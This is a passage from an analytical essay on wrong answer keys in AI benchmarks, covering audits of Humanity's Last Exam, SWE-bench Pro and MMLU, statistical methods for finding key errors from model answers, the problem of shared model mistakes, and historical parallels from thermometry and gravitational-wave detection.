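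Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models match 80% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones. The filter rejects the questions whose answers the models match, which removes 760 sound questions and 2 faulty ones. Of the 238 that remain, 48 are faulty, so filtering has raised the error rate from 5% to about 20%. These numbers are invented, but filtering would tend to raise the error rate with real ones too, because a model that knows the subject will usually fail to match a wrong answer, which makes the question look very hard. Human reviewers then have to find the faulty questions while working at the edge of what experts know.

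The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The article covers a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research. FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis of the published literature, and judged that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers. Conflict with the literature is good evidence against an answer but not proof, since a specialist who writes a question may know that the published papers are out of date.

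Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, later audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the accompanying solution. Several models also attempted every question eight times, and internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence. The team accepted 668 items unchanged. Two expert teams then separately proposed repairs for the items that looked fixable, and internal experts settled on final versions of 1,143 of them. The remaining 689 stayed undecided, for example because the experts disagreed or a question depended on an unstated convention.

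The key was wrong on less of the exam than the nearly three quarters these counts might suggest, because many repairs changed only the written solution, which is not scored. The scores allow a better estimate. A model's gain on the whole exam should equal its gain on the items whose question or answer the team edited, multiplied by the share of such items. For GPT-5.2, that puts the share at 9.95/38.04, or 26%, and four of the other six models in the team's table give the same figure.

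| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Edited items, original | Edited items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
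| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The paper's abstract reports average gains of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 on faulty items, although the table shows a gain of 11.5 points overall for DeepSeek. The models' ranking on the whole exam did not change, but GPT-5.2 rose from third to first on the edited items alone.

However, the top two models gained least from the correction, which doesn't fit independent errors. If a model's wrong answers seldom match the key's, a model with accuracy a loses a·e to a key with error rate e, so the best models should gain most when the key is corrected. The top two had matched the original key on about 20% of the edited items, while DeepSeek and Grok had matched it on about 8%. The better models may have been good at guessing what a garbled question was meant to ask, or the published answers may have been in their training data. The totals fit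 both explanations, and in either case the errors slightly exaggerated the top two models' lead.

Some of the general rise could also be an artefact of the audit. The team used models' answers as part of the evidence for deciding what to repair and how, and repairs that favour those answers will raise models' scores whether or not the repairs are right. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

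Faulty keys also distort the comparison evaluators often make between a model's stated confidence and its success rate. A model that is always right and always certain would look overconfident against the key with six errors, because its stated confidence would be 100% and its score 94%. On the edited items of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures this mismatch on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. More than half of its apparent overconfidence on those items therefore came from errors in the questions and the key.

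### When the auditors disagree

Every figure for a key's error rate comes from an audit, and auditors also apply the concept. OpenAI had two groups of auditors review the same items, in an audit of SWE-bench Pro that it published in July 2026. This benchmark of 731 public programming tasks was the successor that OpenAI had recommended after giving up on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes three stages:

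1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view of their own before they looked at the automated analysis. This route found 249, or 34.1%.

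OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure concerns the kind of fault, such as tests that are too strict or instructions that leave something out, rather than whether a task was broken. Out of 286 flagged tasks, groups of 200 and 249 must share at least 163 and can share at most 200, so the two routes agreed on whether a task was broken in between 57% and 83% of cases. The actual rate is probably towards the upper end, since OpenAI says "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task.

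Two auditors can disagree because one of them missed something. An engineer might notice that a test checks only half of the requested feature, and the agents might agree once it was pointed out. Such oversights seem to explain part of the difference here. The engineers named weak tests of this kind as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. More careful auditing would reduce such disagreements.

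Auditors can also apply different standards. A task may omit a detail that a programmer could infer from nearby code, and auditors have to decide how much inference is fair to expect. In such cases, the error rate has no exact value until they settle what counts as an error, and hiring more engineers will only give a more precise estimate of how engineers tend to decide. Gema and colleagues found that annotators' agreement on whether a question had a fault varied by subject. Agreement, again corrected for chance, was a perfect 1 in formal logic but only 0.64 in human sexuality.

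Even a confident correction can depend on a choice of standard. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers had to give the rate at which a model should accept its own drafts if it does both jobs. The original key had "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, which follows from the mathematics of the method. Their answer is better for a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who ran the experiment might well observe a rate below 1.

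Separate audits are also less independent if they start from the same list. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks in SWE-bench Pro that the filter had passed, so both totals omit any faulty tasks that the filter missed. FrontierMath gives some reason to expect an undercount. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch expected most of the flags to be valid, and the share had risen to 42% by the end of the human review.

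### What a known error rate still permits

An evaluator who knows the key's error rate and a model's score can bound how many sound items the model got right, without assuming anything about whether the model's errors are independent of the key's. If a key has w faulty items and a model matches it on s items, at most w of those matches can be on faulty items. The model is therefore right on at least s − w sound items and at most s. For example, a model that scores 90 against a 100-item key with six errors is right on between 84 and 90 of the 94 sound items (89% to 96%). By the same reasoning, a model that leads another by more than w items must also be ahead on the sound items.

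The claim of rapid progress on SWE-bench Pro remains well supported despite the broken tasks found in the audit. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 tasks to about 587. The engineers' count of broken tasks, the higher one, is 249. Even if the newer model passed all of these and the older one passed none, the newer model would still have passed 168 more of the 482 sound tasks, an improvement of 35 percentage points. But there is little support for preferring a model with 80% to one with 78%, since that is a difference of about 15 tasks, and more than 200 are in doubt.

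Errors in the key can also make a score too high. If no sound solution could pass a broken task, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Pro would be 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 66% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers'. Some of these would be tasks with weak tests that accept incomplete work. In others, the model presumably supplied a detail that the task hadn't asked for, through luck, good judgment or memory. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, and these passes are a good reason to do so, because they make the meaning of top scores unclear.

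How useful a faulty benchmark remains therefore depends on how accurate the models are. GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard even for clever people with internet access. In 2024 its creators estimated that up to a third of the items might be flawed, but argued that it was still useful. The four-option formula supports them for the models of that period. If a third of the key is wrong and the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, a guesser still scores 25% and a perfect model scores 67%. A model that improves from 40% to 60% true accuracy rises from 33% to 44% on the benchmark, a smaller gain but still easy to see.

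The defence needs a further explanation for scores above 67%. A model that scored 90% on the same set would have to match the recorded answer on at least 70% of the flawed items. Either the model shares the key-writers' mistakes, or most of the flaws don't stop a knowledgeable reader from finding the intended answer, or the estimate that a third of the items are flawed was too high. How to interpret the 90% depends heavily on which explanation is right, and only re-examining the flawed items can show that.

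Interpreting a score also requires the error rate for the items that produced it. With an estimated error rate of 6.49% across MMLU, readers can be fairly confident about large differences in the overall score. But the estimated rate for the virology questions is almost nine times as high, and a hospital choosing a model to answer questions about infectious disease would be interested in that part of the benchmark.

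## Using models' answers to find errors in the key

Because experts' time is scarce and models' answers are plentiful, researchers now search records of those answers for signs that a key is wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, for example, records whether each of 71 models answered 13,868 MMLU questions correctly. Such a search depends on a prior belief about the test-takers, as does doubting a key because a haiku editor scored low on it. The belief is usually about how the models' mistakes are related, and if it is false, the search can give badly wrong results.

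### Items that strong models fail

Truong and colleagues begin with the ordinary practice of adding up a model's matches with the key to get one score. They assume that this total captures everything the answers reveal about the model's ability. They also assume that, among models of equal ability, success on one item makes success on another no more likely. Together these assumptions imply the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing:

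P(model i matches the key on item j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. A more able model has a better chance of answering each item correctly, so models that get one item right should tend to do well on the rest of the test. An item that strong models fail and weak ones pass is therefore suspect.

Suppose eight models take a haiku benchmark. Four match 90% of the key and the other four match 60%. On the frost poem, one of the strong models matches the key, but three of the weak ones do. The four models that match on this poem have an average score of 67.5%, and the four that don't have an average of 82.5%. The correlation between matching on the frost poem and the total score is −0.5. It should be positive, so a reviewer should check the frost poem early.

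Truong and colleagues tried three statistics of this kind. For the main test they chose the one that estimates how strongly success on an item goes with success on each other item, then averages those estimates. They used it to pick the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. Experts, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam, then reviewed the items. On the benchmark where the method did best, they confirmed a fault in 42 of the 50 items (84%).

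Many of these faults lie outside the key. In one arithmetic question, the key correctly gives seven dollars, but the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". One question in the Thai exam asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the scanning software misread the Thai numeral for seven in one of the options as the similar-looking numeral for three, so none of the options was right.

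The 84% also needs a baseline, because a reviewer who picked items at random would find some faults too. When people inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they judged about 30 faulty. By the paper's percentages, 28 of those were grading faults, one was an ambiguous question and one was a wrong answer in the key. OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the same 100 questions and identified faulty ones with 98% precision. Because only one of the faults was a wrong answer, this result is hardly any evidence that a model can find errors in a key.

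The statistic can also flag a sound item. If a benchmark mixes two skills, and models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other, items that test the rarer skill will look suspicious. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that a human exam may have tens of thousands of test-takers, while many benchmarks have results from fewer than 100 models, often with similar training data. On GSM8K, a larger share of the flagged items had real faults as the team added models and organisations. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

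A more basic limit is that the key determines which models count as strong. If somebody reversed every answer in a yes-or-no key, each model's item results and total score would flip, but every item's correlation with the total would stay the same. A key that is only partly wrong can also mislead the statistic. Suppose someone built a large haiku benchmark by counting syllables, so that models that count syllables score best, but once marked a short haiku as 1 by mistake. The top models would all fail that item, so the statistic would flag the only short haiku that was marked correctly.

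Reviewers used models' responses to decide where to look, but people who knew medicine, Thai or arithmetic had to read the questions to establish the 42 faults. Stanford AI Lab's summary for general readers therefore goes too far in concluding that a benchmark's quality cannot be assumed from expertise alone and must be inferred from models' responses.

### Estimating accuracy without a key

Truong and colleagues still need the key to mark the answers. Other methods estimate the accuracy of several judges only from their agreement with one another. Dawid and Skene published one in 1979 for doctors who assess the same patients and disagree. Hui and Walter published one for medical tests in 1980, and Batchelder and Romney published "Test theory without an answer key" in 1988.

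Take three people who each sort a large pile of poems into haiku and other poems. An editor is right 90% of the time, a poet 80% and a student 70%, but nobody knows these figures. Assume that each of them is equally accurate on haiku and on other poems. Assume also that their judgements have conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one judge's error makes another judge's error no more likely. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q:

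Agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

2p − 1 is a judge's margin over chance. It is 0 for a judge who flips a coin and 1 for a judge who is always right.

| Pair | Observed agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Editor and poet | 74% | 0.48 |
| Editor and student | 66% | 0.32 |
| Poet and student | 62% | 0.24 |

We can find the editor's accuracy by multiplying the two entries that involve her and dividing by the one that doesn't, which gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This is the square of her margin, so her margin is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the poet a margin of 0.6 and the student a margin of 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%. The calculation recovers all three accuracies without anyone having to know which poems were haiku.

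We can then use these accuracies to produce a key. Suppose half the poems in the pile are haiku, and the editor calls one poem a haiku while the poet and the student say it isn't. The odds that the editor is right are 9 to (4 × 7/3), or 27 to 28. That gives her a 49% chance of being right, so the two less accurate judges together slightly outweigh her.

Dawid and Skene's method allows for more judges, more possible answers, and judges who are better at recognising some answers than others. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, estimates each judge's error rates from them, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the answers stop changing. Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers use them on two groups with different rates of disease. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, so each group supplies three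 independent frequencies, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the rate of disease in each group. The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups.

Batchelder and Romney's work is closely connected with anthropology, where a researcher may want to learn what a community believes but have no answer key. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses the related cultural consensus theory to estimate one key from people's answers and another from language models' answers, for each country and subject. It treats the human key as ground truth and measures how often the models' key matches it. It also checks whether the models agree with one another more than the people do. When the goal is to learn what a community thinks, unusually close agreement among models may be a fault, because it hides real differences of opinion.

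All these methods face the problem of the reversed key. If the three judges were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree exactly as often as in the table. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that the judges do better than chance. That assumption is safe for limericks, but it may be false for short haiku if most of the judges learned the 5-7-5 rule at school.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they can make the method's estimates wrong even when every judge beats chance. Suppose two students are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer because they had the same teacher. Their errors are independent of the editor's. They agree with each other 100% of the time, and each agrees with the editor 66% of the time. The formula now gives the editor a squared margin of 0.32 × 0.32 / 1, so her margin is 0.32 and her estimated accuracy is 66%. Both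 students' estimated accuracy is 100%. Nobody could tell from the three sets of answers alone that these estimates are wrong.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key's, their agreement can be treated as evidence that the key is wrong, but models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose a key is right on about 90% of its items, and two such models are right on about 70%, with identical mistakes. Using their agreement to correct the key would replace many correct answers with wrong ones.

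### How often models share mistakes

Real models' mistakes are far from independent, though the problem is not as bad as with the two students. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) studied three models' answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. When the team shuffled the answers so that it compared answers to unrelated questions, the figure fell to 26% or 27%.

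The 64% to 74% figure is probably a little high, because "wrong" here means only that an answer differs from the key. If the key has an error and two models both give the right answer, their answers count as a shared mistake. To measure how dependent the models' errors are, one would first have to correct the key.

A vote among twelve models gives another sign that models' mistakes are not independent. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested the models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks. The majority vote matched the key on 88.0% of questions, no better than the best single model, which matched it on 88.3%. The twelve models averaged a little over 80%. If twelve judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, more than half of them would be right on about 98% of yes-or-no questions, and a vote on four-option questions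 should do even better. Errors in the keys may explain some of this ten-point shortfall, but probably not all of it.

Different models can make the same mistake because they were trained on the same text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines laws that the European Union published with an error and later corrected. In the study, five models answered 59 questions without being given the documents. More than half of the answers followed neither version of the text. On nine questions, all five models gave the same version, and on three of those it was the erroneous one. For example, all five said that a certain test is not mandatory for plastics in contact with food, as the original text stated, but the corrected law requires the test.

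If the person writing the key consulted the uncorrected law, the key would contain the same error as the models' answers. Every model would then match the key, and a search for disagreements would miss the item. If the writer used the corrected law, all five models would contradict a correct answer and make it look suspicious.

Models may also have been trained on the key itself, and a model that remembers a benchmark's answers can't serve as an independent check on them. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The best model succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, as judged by another model. This doesn't prove that it remembered them, because a clever reader can sometimes infer a question from its options. But the models also matched the key more often on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points on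 average, as one would expect if they had seen some of the recorded answers.

### When every model disagrees with the key

The statistic that Truong and colleagues use can't show whether an item that every model fails is faulty, because a result that never varies doesn't correlate with anything. Such items may be faulty or merely hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives examples from VQA v2, a collection of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. The official answer to one question that every model failed is "photoshop", which only one of the ten people gave. A more promising sign of an error in the key is that every model fails an item with the same answer.

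In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared models' answers with the MMLU answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts preferred an option that neither the key nor the models had chosen.

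One of the disputed questions is what happens to American net exports and GDP when somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. The key's answer is that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models' answer is correct, because GDP measures what a country produces. The purchase adds to consumption exactly as much as the import subtracts from net exports.

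This is a good record, though 34 of the 63 errors provide better evidence than the other 29. Gema and colleagues' experts had already corrected those 34 in their own review of MMLU. Yue and Vance identified the other 29 themselves, after the models' disagreement drew attention to the questions. Someone who knows that twelve models chose option B may find the arguments for B more convincing than they are.

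Looking for unanimous disagreement with the key also missed most of the known errors. The earlier review had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously rejected the original key on only 34 of these (40%). On the rest, the models were split or some of them were misled.

The two lists of errors allow a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The expert review found 34 of the 63 errors exposed by the models' unanimity, or 54%. If it found the same share of all errors, its 85 corrections imply about 158 wrong answers in the key, or 2.9% of the questions, and about 44 of those are on neither list. This calculation also assumes that the experts and the models find errors independently. If blatant errors are easy for both to catch, as seems likely,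 the true total is higher.

Correcting these keys would raise all twelve models' scores by the same 61 marks, or 1.1 percentage points, without changing their ranking, because all twelve gave the same answer to each disputed question. Errors in the key on questions the models answered differently can change a ranking, but a search for unanimous disagreement with the key misses them.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, seem to report the opposite result. They warn that a medical question-answering system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Their main system samples eight answers to each question. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, all eight samples agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong according to the benchmark's key. The rates were 17.7% and 22.3% on two other medical sets, and 79.0% on a set of expert-level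 questions.

However, the eight answers all came from Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, so they are less independent than answers from eight different models would be. *Unanimously Wrong* also counts every conflict with the key as the model's mistake, so some of the 100 could be errors in the key.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that not all the unanimous answers marked wrong are due to errors in the key. The team retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Across the three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases marked wrong, but only in 3.3% to 5.5% of those marked right. If the model had been right in all the cases marked wrong, one would expect its answer to change about equally often in both groups. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model may also be less sure of right answers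 to hard questions.

One model giving the same answer when the options are reordered is also not equivalent to several models agreeing. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes a test in which models saw each of 1,700 questions eight times, with the options in different orders. Two versions of the model Jev chose the same answer all eight times on 57.7% and 59.1% of the questions, and more than a third of those answers were wrong by the key. Across twelve models, the share of questions that got the same wrong answer all eight times ranged from 12.1% to 27.0%.

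Degtiarev and colleagues audited MMStar with three different models, two of them small. They found 134 questions on which every readable model answer was the same option and the key had a different one. Nobody has reviewed these by hand, and the team calls them candidates. An early version of their program found only 12 because it filled in some of the models' answers from the key, which made the models appear to agree with it.

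| Test-takers | Unanimous conflicts with the key | Share of all questions | What became of the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models from three companies, on MMLU | 69 | 1.3% | Key wrong in all 63 resolved cases |
| Three models, on MMStar | 134 | 8.9% | They await human review |
| One small model sampled eight times, on MedQA | 100 | About 8% | They count as the model's mistakes |

These results are compatible. When the models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the chance that the key is wrong depends on two rates: how often the key is wrong and the models agree on another answer, and how often the key is right and they agree on a mistake. Suppose 3% of a key is wrong, and the models unanimously disagree with the key on 40% of those errors, as Yue and Vance's did. That produces conflicts on 1.2% of questions. If the models also share a mistake on 0.1% of the correctly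 keyed questions, about 93% of all conflicts are key errors, but if that rate is 8%, only about 13% are.

Unanimous disagreement with a key is therefore stronger evidence of an error in it when the test-takers rarely all make the same mistake. An evaluator can't learn how often they do by counting conflicts with the key, because she has to know who was right in at least a sample of them. Yue and Vance's 63 resolved cases provide that sample for their twelve models on MMLU. The rate may be different for questions about photographs, or for a subject in which all the models learned from the same faulty source.

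### Keys that models write

A benchmark's makers can save even more expert time by having a model write the key. Suppose they defend it as follows:

1. The models that checked the answers come from different companies than the model that wrote them.
2. Models from different companies make independent mistakes.
3. Several models graded every answer, and averaging their grades removes individual errors.
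4. A leading model agrees with the key on 98% of the items.

Conclusion: at most 2% of the key is wrong.

Premise 1 is easy to verify, but premise 2 doesn't follow from it. Rival companies train their models on many of the same books and websites. In the MMStar audit, two of the models had openly published weights and the third came from OpenAI, yet they shared most of their wrong options. Errors may well be less dependent between different companies' models than between versions of one company's model, but measuring how much less requires items whose answers somebody has established in another way.

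The averaging in premise 3 removes only the part of the error that the judges don't share. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges leaves 60% of a single judge's error variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 50%. For example, if all the judges give high marks to fluent explanations, adding more of them won't prevent a fluent wrong answer from being overrated.

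Premise 4 can support the conclusion, but only with an assumption about shared mistakes. Let e be the share of the key that is wrong, d the share of items on which the checking model disagrees with the key, and r the share of the key's mistakes that the checking model repeats. The checker must disagree with the key at least on the mistakes it doesn't repeat, so d is at least e(1 − r). Hence:

e ≤ d / (1 − r)

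If the checker disagrees with 2% of the key and repeats none of its mistakes, at most 2% of the key is wrong, as the makers claim. If the checker repeats 70% of the mistakes, the limit is 6.7%, and if it repeats 90%, the limit is 20%. If it repeats all of them, perfect agreement is compatible with any error rate. The makers can't estimate r, the share of mistakes repeated, from agreement among models, because r describes the cases in which agreement is misleading.

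This argument is also circular in Alston's sense if the only reason to trust the checking model is its high score on other benchmarks with model-written keys. Even a small error rate may matter more in a model-written key than in one written by people, because models from the same family as the key-writer are especially likely to share its mistakes.

A model-written key can still be acceptable if its answers are checked independently. If a model writes a multiplication problem and a calculator confirms that the product is 408, it doesn't matter who wrote the answer. This defence is weakest for questions that no program can check and few people are qualified to answer, which is where benchmark makers most want to use it.

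### Checking only the failures

Looking for unanimous answers, like most other ways of searching through models' answers, directs reviewers to items where the models' answers differ from the key. This biases any score evaluators compute afterwards, though it seems efficient. Suppose a model matches the key on 85 of 100 items. The model is right and the key is wrong on 4 of the 15 mismatches, and both are wrong in the same way on 3 of the 85 matches.

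| | Matches with the key | Mismatches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 85 | 15 | 85 |
| After a review of the mismatches only | 89 | 11 | 89 |
| After a review of every item | 86 | 14 | 86 |

Reviewing only the mismatches between a model's answers and the key can raise the model's score but never lower it, because nobody checks the answers that match. Here the score rises by four points, but correcting the errors that worked in the model's favour would have cancelled three of those points.

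The bias also affects comparisons between models. If a company reviews only its own model's failures, every correction to the key adds a mark to that model's score and takes one away from any rival that had matched the faulty answer. Even if each correction is right, the revised ranking will favour the company's model. Reviewing only unanimous failures doesn't favour any participating model over the others, but it makes all of them look better than a full review would.

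In their medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal took some precautions when they used models' answers to look for errors in the key. Their twelve main models all missed 107 of the 3,076 questions and all solved 1,448. From the missed questions, the researchers selected those on which at least eight models gave the same answer, different from the key's. When they audited the key, they included 60 questions that the models had solved, as controls, and instructed a reviewer to defend the key.

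Controls, which are questions where the models and the key agree, show whether an auditor finds fault too readily. Suppose an auditor rejects the key on 30 of 50 missed questions. If it also rejects the key on 15 of the 60 controls, many of the 30 rejections are doubtful too. If it rejects the key on none of the controls, the 30 are more credible. A reviewer assigned to defend the key helps keep the auditor from siding with eight models just because there are eight of them. For example, this reviewer might point out that the patient's age rules out the popular answer.

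Sixty controls are too few to show that the solved questions are sound. Even if an auditor found no errors in 60 randomly chosen ones, that result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 5%, or about 72 wrong answers in the key for the 1,448 questions that all twelve models solved, though so many errors seem unlikely in widely used exam questions.

The study's auditor was also a language model, which is a bigger weakness in the controls than their number. The controls can reveal an auditor that reports too many errors, but not one that makes the same mistakes as the models it is checking. If the key-writer, the twelve models and the auditor all learned an outdated treatment from the same textbooks, the auditor will approve that answer whenever it appears among the controls.

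## Checking and revising the key with outside evidence

The people who built the first thermometers had no correct thermometer to check them against. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it heats up, an investigator would have to compare its height in the tube with the true temperature, but could learn the true temperature only from a thermometer. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, published a book in 2004 about how investigators still ended up with good thermometers. NYU's lecture slides *Inventing Temperature* reproduce many of the measurements he discusses.

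Investigators first looked for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame in about 1600, and later candidates included melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Boiling water seemed a better choice until Jean-André De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to remove the dissolved air and found that the water then boiled at 112°C. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the steam instead. In 1842 François Marcet found that steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C even when the water below it was above 105°C. The steam point had worked as a standard for decades before John Aitken discovered, around 1880, that it was steady only because air normally contains dust.

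Two fixed points don't determine what a thermometer should read between them. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all agreed at 0 and 100, but when the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. In a mixture he calculated to be at 40°C, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, so he preferred mercury. But the calculation he used as his answer key assumed that every degree takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

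In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault used a test that assumed much less, checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed. When one made of ordinary glass read 354°C, one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, and Regnault decided to use nothing else above 100°C. His test assumed only that a thing can't have two temperatures at once, which Chang calls the principle of single value. It could not prove that air thermometers were right, since thermometers of the same type can agree and still be wrong. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that, for Chang, somebody still had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

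In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, people begin with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They originally trusted thermometers because the readings mostly matched what felt hot and cold. Later, if lukewarm water felt cool to a hand that had been in hot water and warm to a hand that had been in cold, they trusted the thermometer over their hands.

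The editors of a haiku benchmark could proceed in the same way, starting with poems that everyone accepts as haiku and using the resulting definition to reconsider doubtful ones. But the principle of single value doesn't carry over from thermometry. Readings of 354 and 360.5 for the same temperature can't both be right, whereas two editors who disagree about a poem on the border between haiku and senryu may both be applying the concept well. Temperature also has effects that don't depend on anyone's opinion of it, such as melting wax, while a poem's being a haiku has effects only through readers who already have the concept.

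### Calibrating on a known answer

Physicists faced a similar circularity in the 1970s. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed that a large aluminium bar in his laboratory was detecting about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. Six other experiments found none. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that the physicists could not settle the matter by experiment alone. They had to judge a detector by whether it gave the right result, but they needed a good detector to know what the right result was. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

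The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that one can test a detector on a signal of known strength. According to Nautilus, Weber's critics had put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. They had also exchanged data and programs, and found no waves when they tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data.

Collins doubted that this had to end the dispute, because the pulse was only a substitute for a gravity wave. Feiten reports that one researcher objected that an electrical push on one end of a bar isn't equivalent to a wave that acts on the whole bar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin considers the gravity-wave case not at all typical of physics. In a joint 2016 chapter, Franklin and Collins no longer treat their disagreement as one of deep principle, but they still differ over method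 and what particular scientists were trying to do.

Calibration helped, even if Collins is right that it didn't compel anyone to agree. It replaced the question of whether Weber's waves existed with whether a pulse is enough like a wave, which physicists could investigate without knowing what was arriving from space.

A benchmark's makers can test how accurately people check a key by planting items whose answers are already known. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with experts who checked claims in long research reports written by AI systems. The team put mistakes into genuine sentences from the reports. One change credited two papers with each other's findings. Another turned "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells into one per 300. Confirming that these sentences were false was much easier than checking a claim from scratch, because the team had to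 verify only that its own change had made the sentence wrong. The team also planted some true claims, each narrow in scope and supported by a source.

The experts were PhD students who checked reports on questions from their own specialities and knew there were hidden tests. Working alone, they classified 60.8% of the planted claims correctly.

Collins's doubt about substitutes applies to the planted claims. The team had falsified 120 of the 143 claims in the test set (84%), whereas only 27% of the claims outside it lacked support. Someone who rejected every claim in the test set unread would have scored 84%, well above the experts' 60.8%. The experts' score is therefore good evidence that they missed many of the inserted mistakes, but because the set had only 23 true claims, it is weak evidence of how often they would reject a true one. A test set with the same mixture as the real reports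 would have been a better calibration.

### Proofs, programs and later events

Some answers can be checked without relying on an expert's opinion of the answer, although each method leaves something for a person to judge.

A formal proof, which a computer checks step by step, can still prove the wrong statement. Suppose a question asks whether a − b + b always equals a. For integers, it does. But in Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. If the key-writer chose the counting numbers by mistake, Lean would accept a valid proof that the answer is no.

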